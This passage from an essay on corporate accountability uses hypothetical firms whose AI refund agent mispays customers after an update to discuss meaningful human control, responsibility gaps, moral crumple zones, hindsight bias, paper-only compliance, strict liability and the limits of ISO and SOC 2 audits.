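A firm needs a "yes" to all five questions. Firm B has good answers to the last two, since the email reached an engineer who could stop the agent and did. But it fails the first, because the warning didn't come from any control. Firm D fails the third.

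Firm A didn't foresee this update, but checking whether payments are correct catches wrong payments whatever causes them. Such a check is therefore a precaution even against faults a firm couldn't have predicted. This matters because, as Reed and colleagues point out, legal responsibility for a machine's failure isn't absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took.

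The five questions aren't a legal test. Firm B's directors may not have acted in bad faith, and a regulator would still have to consider what a particular manager could reasonably have done. The same documents would be evidence in both cases.

### What makes human control meaningful

Under the five questions, a person who gets a warning and stops the agent counts as being in control of it. Philosophers have set a stricter standard for control, at first for weapons that select their own targets. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the attack but hardly controls it.

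*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. It adapts them from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it would respond to good reasons for acting differently and is the person's own.

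Tracking requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and that it would still have done so if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so its correct answers didn't show that it was tracking the animals.

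"The system" includes people. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) explains that staff can supply the response if the software doesn't. The relevant reason at both retailers is that the firm should pay only valid claims. After the update, the agent stopped responding properly to that reason. Firm A's staff noticed and its owner acted, so the firm as a whole still tracked the reason, though a day late. Firm B's results had been just as good until 13 September, but it had set up nothing that would respond if they turned bad.

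Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two conditions. They must be in a position to understand what the system can do and its possible effects, and to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for one person to meet the first condition and another to meet the second. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

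Firm B has the same problem. Its engineer knew that an update could change the agent's behaviour, but he thought refunds were customer service's responsibility. The head of customer service knew she would have to answer for refunds, but she believed the supplier tested every update. Firm A's mandate named an owner, and she had seen six months of error rates.

The theory doesn't specify how quickly a system must respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. An evening check may be enough for £65 refunds, but it would be far too late for an agent that changes patients' prescriptions. A firm can also be in control and still act badly. If managers told an agent to reject valid claims and it did, they could meet both conditions, and the evidence of their control would help prove the case against them.

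### Four gaps in responsibility

People often say AI creates a "responsibility gap", meaning it causes harm that nobody can fairly answer for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue there are at least four such gaps, and that closing one can leave the others open.

| Gap | What may be missing | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Perhaps nobody at the firm does | Each employee can say that checking was someone else's job |
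| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The owner can explain why she trusted the agent and why she stopped it | Staff can say only that they trusted the supplier |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to citizens | Doesn't arise, because the firm is private | Doesn't arise, but would if a council used the agent to pay benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | The checkers and the owner | Nobody had the job |

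Firm A may have a culpability gap, and that seems acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to a bridge that collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable, but object that nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable for AI, and they don't want engineers to settle it alone. On that view, Firm A's managers should be able to explain why they chose five errors as the limit, beyond saying that the technical team recommended it.

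Someone at Firm B gave the agent the power to make payments, and someone approved its launch without any checks. The firm might argue that the agent acted autonomously and that nobody could have predicted what it did. Medsker and Virmani call this appeal to autonomy a "terminal explanation", because it seems to account for the failure while hiding the human decisions behind it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager can be culpable for releasing a system while knowing its behaviour is hard to predict. If so, the agent's unpredictability counts against whoever approved the launch.

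*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides philosophers into those who doubt that these gaps exist, those who accept them but aren't worried, and those who are worried but disagree about whether anyone can fill them. Their disagreement matters more for Firm A than for Firm B, where somebody could easily have arranged a daily check.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone a person with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

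One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Elish argues that the attention on the operators hid the people who had designed their working conditions, without claiming that the operators did nothing wrong.

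A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some of the blame also belongs to Uber, for testing unready technology on public roads, and to the state's authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

The support worker is the easiest person to blame at Firm B. Suppose his job description includes "monitors the refund agent". He could read customers' emails but couldn't see the payments or stop the agent, and without him the loss would have continued into Wednesday. Dismissing him would give the firm no more control.

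Firm A's owner is a fairer person to question, because she had the results and the power to stop the agent. But if she asked for checks during the day and an executive refused to pay for them, that executive should explain why the loss lasted until the evening.

### Judging a decision after it has gone wrong

Anyone who reads these files after 14 September knows the outcome. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly. Both could lead a judge to think that Firm A should obviously have checked more.

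Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight by asking people whether a city should pay staff to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of those deciding beforehand said yes, while 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had happened said the city should have paid. Warning some participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

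Those participants weren't judges, but training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 paper by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

Firms that expect a biased judge may take too much care. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) reaches this conclusion about auditors using a mathematical model. For Firm A, too much care might mean checking all 2,400 decisions every day. At four minutes each and £15 an hour, that would cost £2,400 a day to find errors that normally cost £780. Making the law more lenient by capping damages or requiring gross negligence doesn't generally help in the model. Because the model concerns auditors, it is only weak evidence of how directors would behave.

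A better remedy is to hide the outcome from whoever assesses the controls. A reviewer could receive the files of Firms A and B up to 13 September, mixed with files from firms that had no loss, and say which controls were adequate. If the reviewer approved Firm A's controls and not Firm B's, the £18,720 loss couldn't have influenced the verdict. Hiding the outcome would also correct a bias in Firm B's favour, since both firms made about 12 wrong payments a day until the update.

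Hiding the outcome doesn't work for every question, because a reviewer must know the cause before asking whether a control was relevant to it. The reviewer can still reduce the bias by asking what the firm knew at the time, such as whether the supplier had changed the model before.

### Compliance for show

A firm that knows it will face the five questions could produce documents to answer them and change nothing else. In Board Agenda's *How to avoid an AI failure* (2026), Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse distinguish accountability (whose name is on the approval) from answerability (whether someone can explain why the decision was justified). They describe a board that approves a recruitment tool after the supplier vouches for it and the lawyers and compliance staff sign off. When the tool seems to reject too many people from certain backgrounds, the directors have all the paperwork but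 can't explain why they thought the tool was fair.

Interviewing the people named in the file is a good way to expose this. Firm A's owner should be able to describe the false alarm in May without a script. But an articulate director can explain a control that never operated, so the records need testing too.

Faking results is harder than writing a policy. If the agent's error rate is really 0.5%, Firm A's staff should find no errors on about 37% of days, one on 37%, two on 18% and three or more on 8%. A clerk who ticks every box without looking will report no errors day after day. The chance of ten clean samples in a row is about one in 23,000, so such a run means either the agent has improved or nobody is checking. An investigator can find out which by rechecking the same decisions.

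Monitoring can be for show. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the ability to observe an agent can replace accountability for it, particularly if the evidence arrives too late to intervene. Of the 63 public documents they examined, only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action. They also point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment comes too late to count as consent. Firm A checks decisions after paying, so it can't claim that staff approved Tuesday's payments, only that it had limited how long a fault like this would last.

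### Should victims be paid whatever care the firm took?

Suppose 30 of each firm's 288 wrong payments went to the wrong customers, leaving 30 people without refunds they were owed. Firm A's careful checking doesn't help them. They couldn't have inspected either firm's controls, and both firms chose to use the agent and profit from it. This is the argument for strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it without proof of fault. The EU's product liability rules already work this way for some kinds of harm. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove.

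The argument is right about compensation. Both firms should pay the 30 customers immediately, without waiting for investigations into their controls.

But payment doesn't establish who was responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. If the two firms' payments were the only consequence, an executive who ignored every warning would be treated the same as one who acted on them.

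Defenders of strict liability can reply that it rewards control anyway, because a firm that catches faults early has less to pay. Firm A's daily check, for example, would save it tens of thousands of pounds compared with a longer fault. The incentive is weaker if people don't notice the harm and never claim. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that some companies can easily afford to pay, and that liability doesn't cover risky conduct that hasn't yet caused provable harm. Firm B ran its agent for months without checking it. Strict liability would have cost it nothing until somebody could prove a loss, but a regulator or an auditor could have found the problem by asking for its error rate.

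### What audits and certificates can establish

Companies often turn to outsiders for proof of control. Mills observes that, without comprehensive national or international rules, firms look to voluntary standards such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main ISO standard for governing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Independent bodies audit companies against the standard and issue certificates, which usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

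A certificate is evidence that an outsider examined the management system and found it met the standard. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a reader should first check whether it covers the agent that caused the harm. Even then, the certificate applies to the management system and doesn't guarantee the agent's error rate. Firm A might never have applied for a certificate. Firm D could have earned one in May, when its clerk was still checking decisions, and it would still have been valid on 14 September.

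An audit of the control itself can establish more. In SOC 2, a common American framework for technology suppliers, a Type 1 report covers only the design of controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. Firm D could have passed a Type 1 audit in May, but a Type 2 audit covering the summer should have revealed the missing samples.

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor tests. Suppose Firm A's staff had skipped the check on 20 of the 197 days before the update. An auditor who asked for the check results for 25 randomly chosen days would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of the skipped days. To find out whether staff had checked properly on the other days, the auditor would have to repeat some of the checks.

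The company usually agrees the audit's scope, and an auditor who examines only the documents that managers supply may lend credibility to a control that exists only on paper. No auditor can confirm beforehand that a control will address the cause of the next accident, or that its owner will act when a real alarm arrives, though watching an unannounced rehearsal would give some indication. A much simpler test would have been enough for Firm D. If an outsider had asked on 1 September to see the previous week's samples, the firm would have learned two weeks before the update that nobody was taking them.
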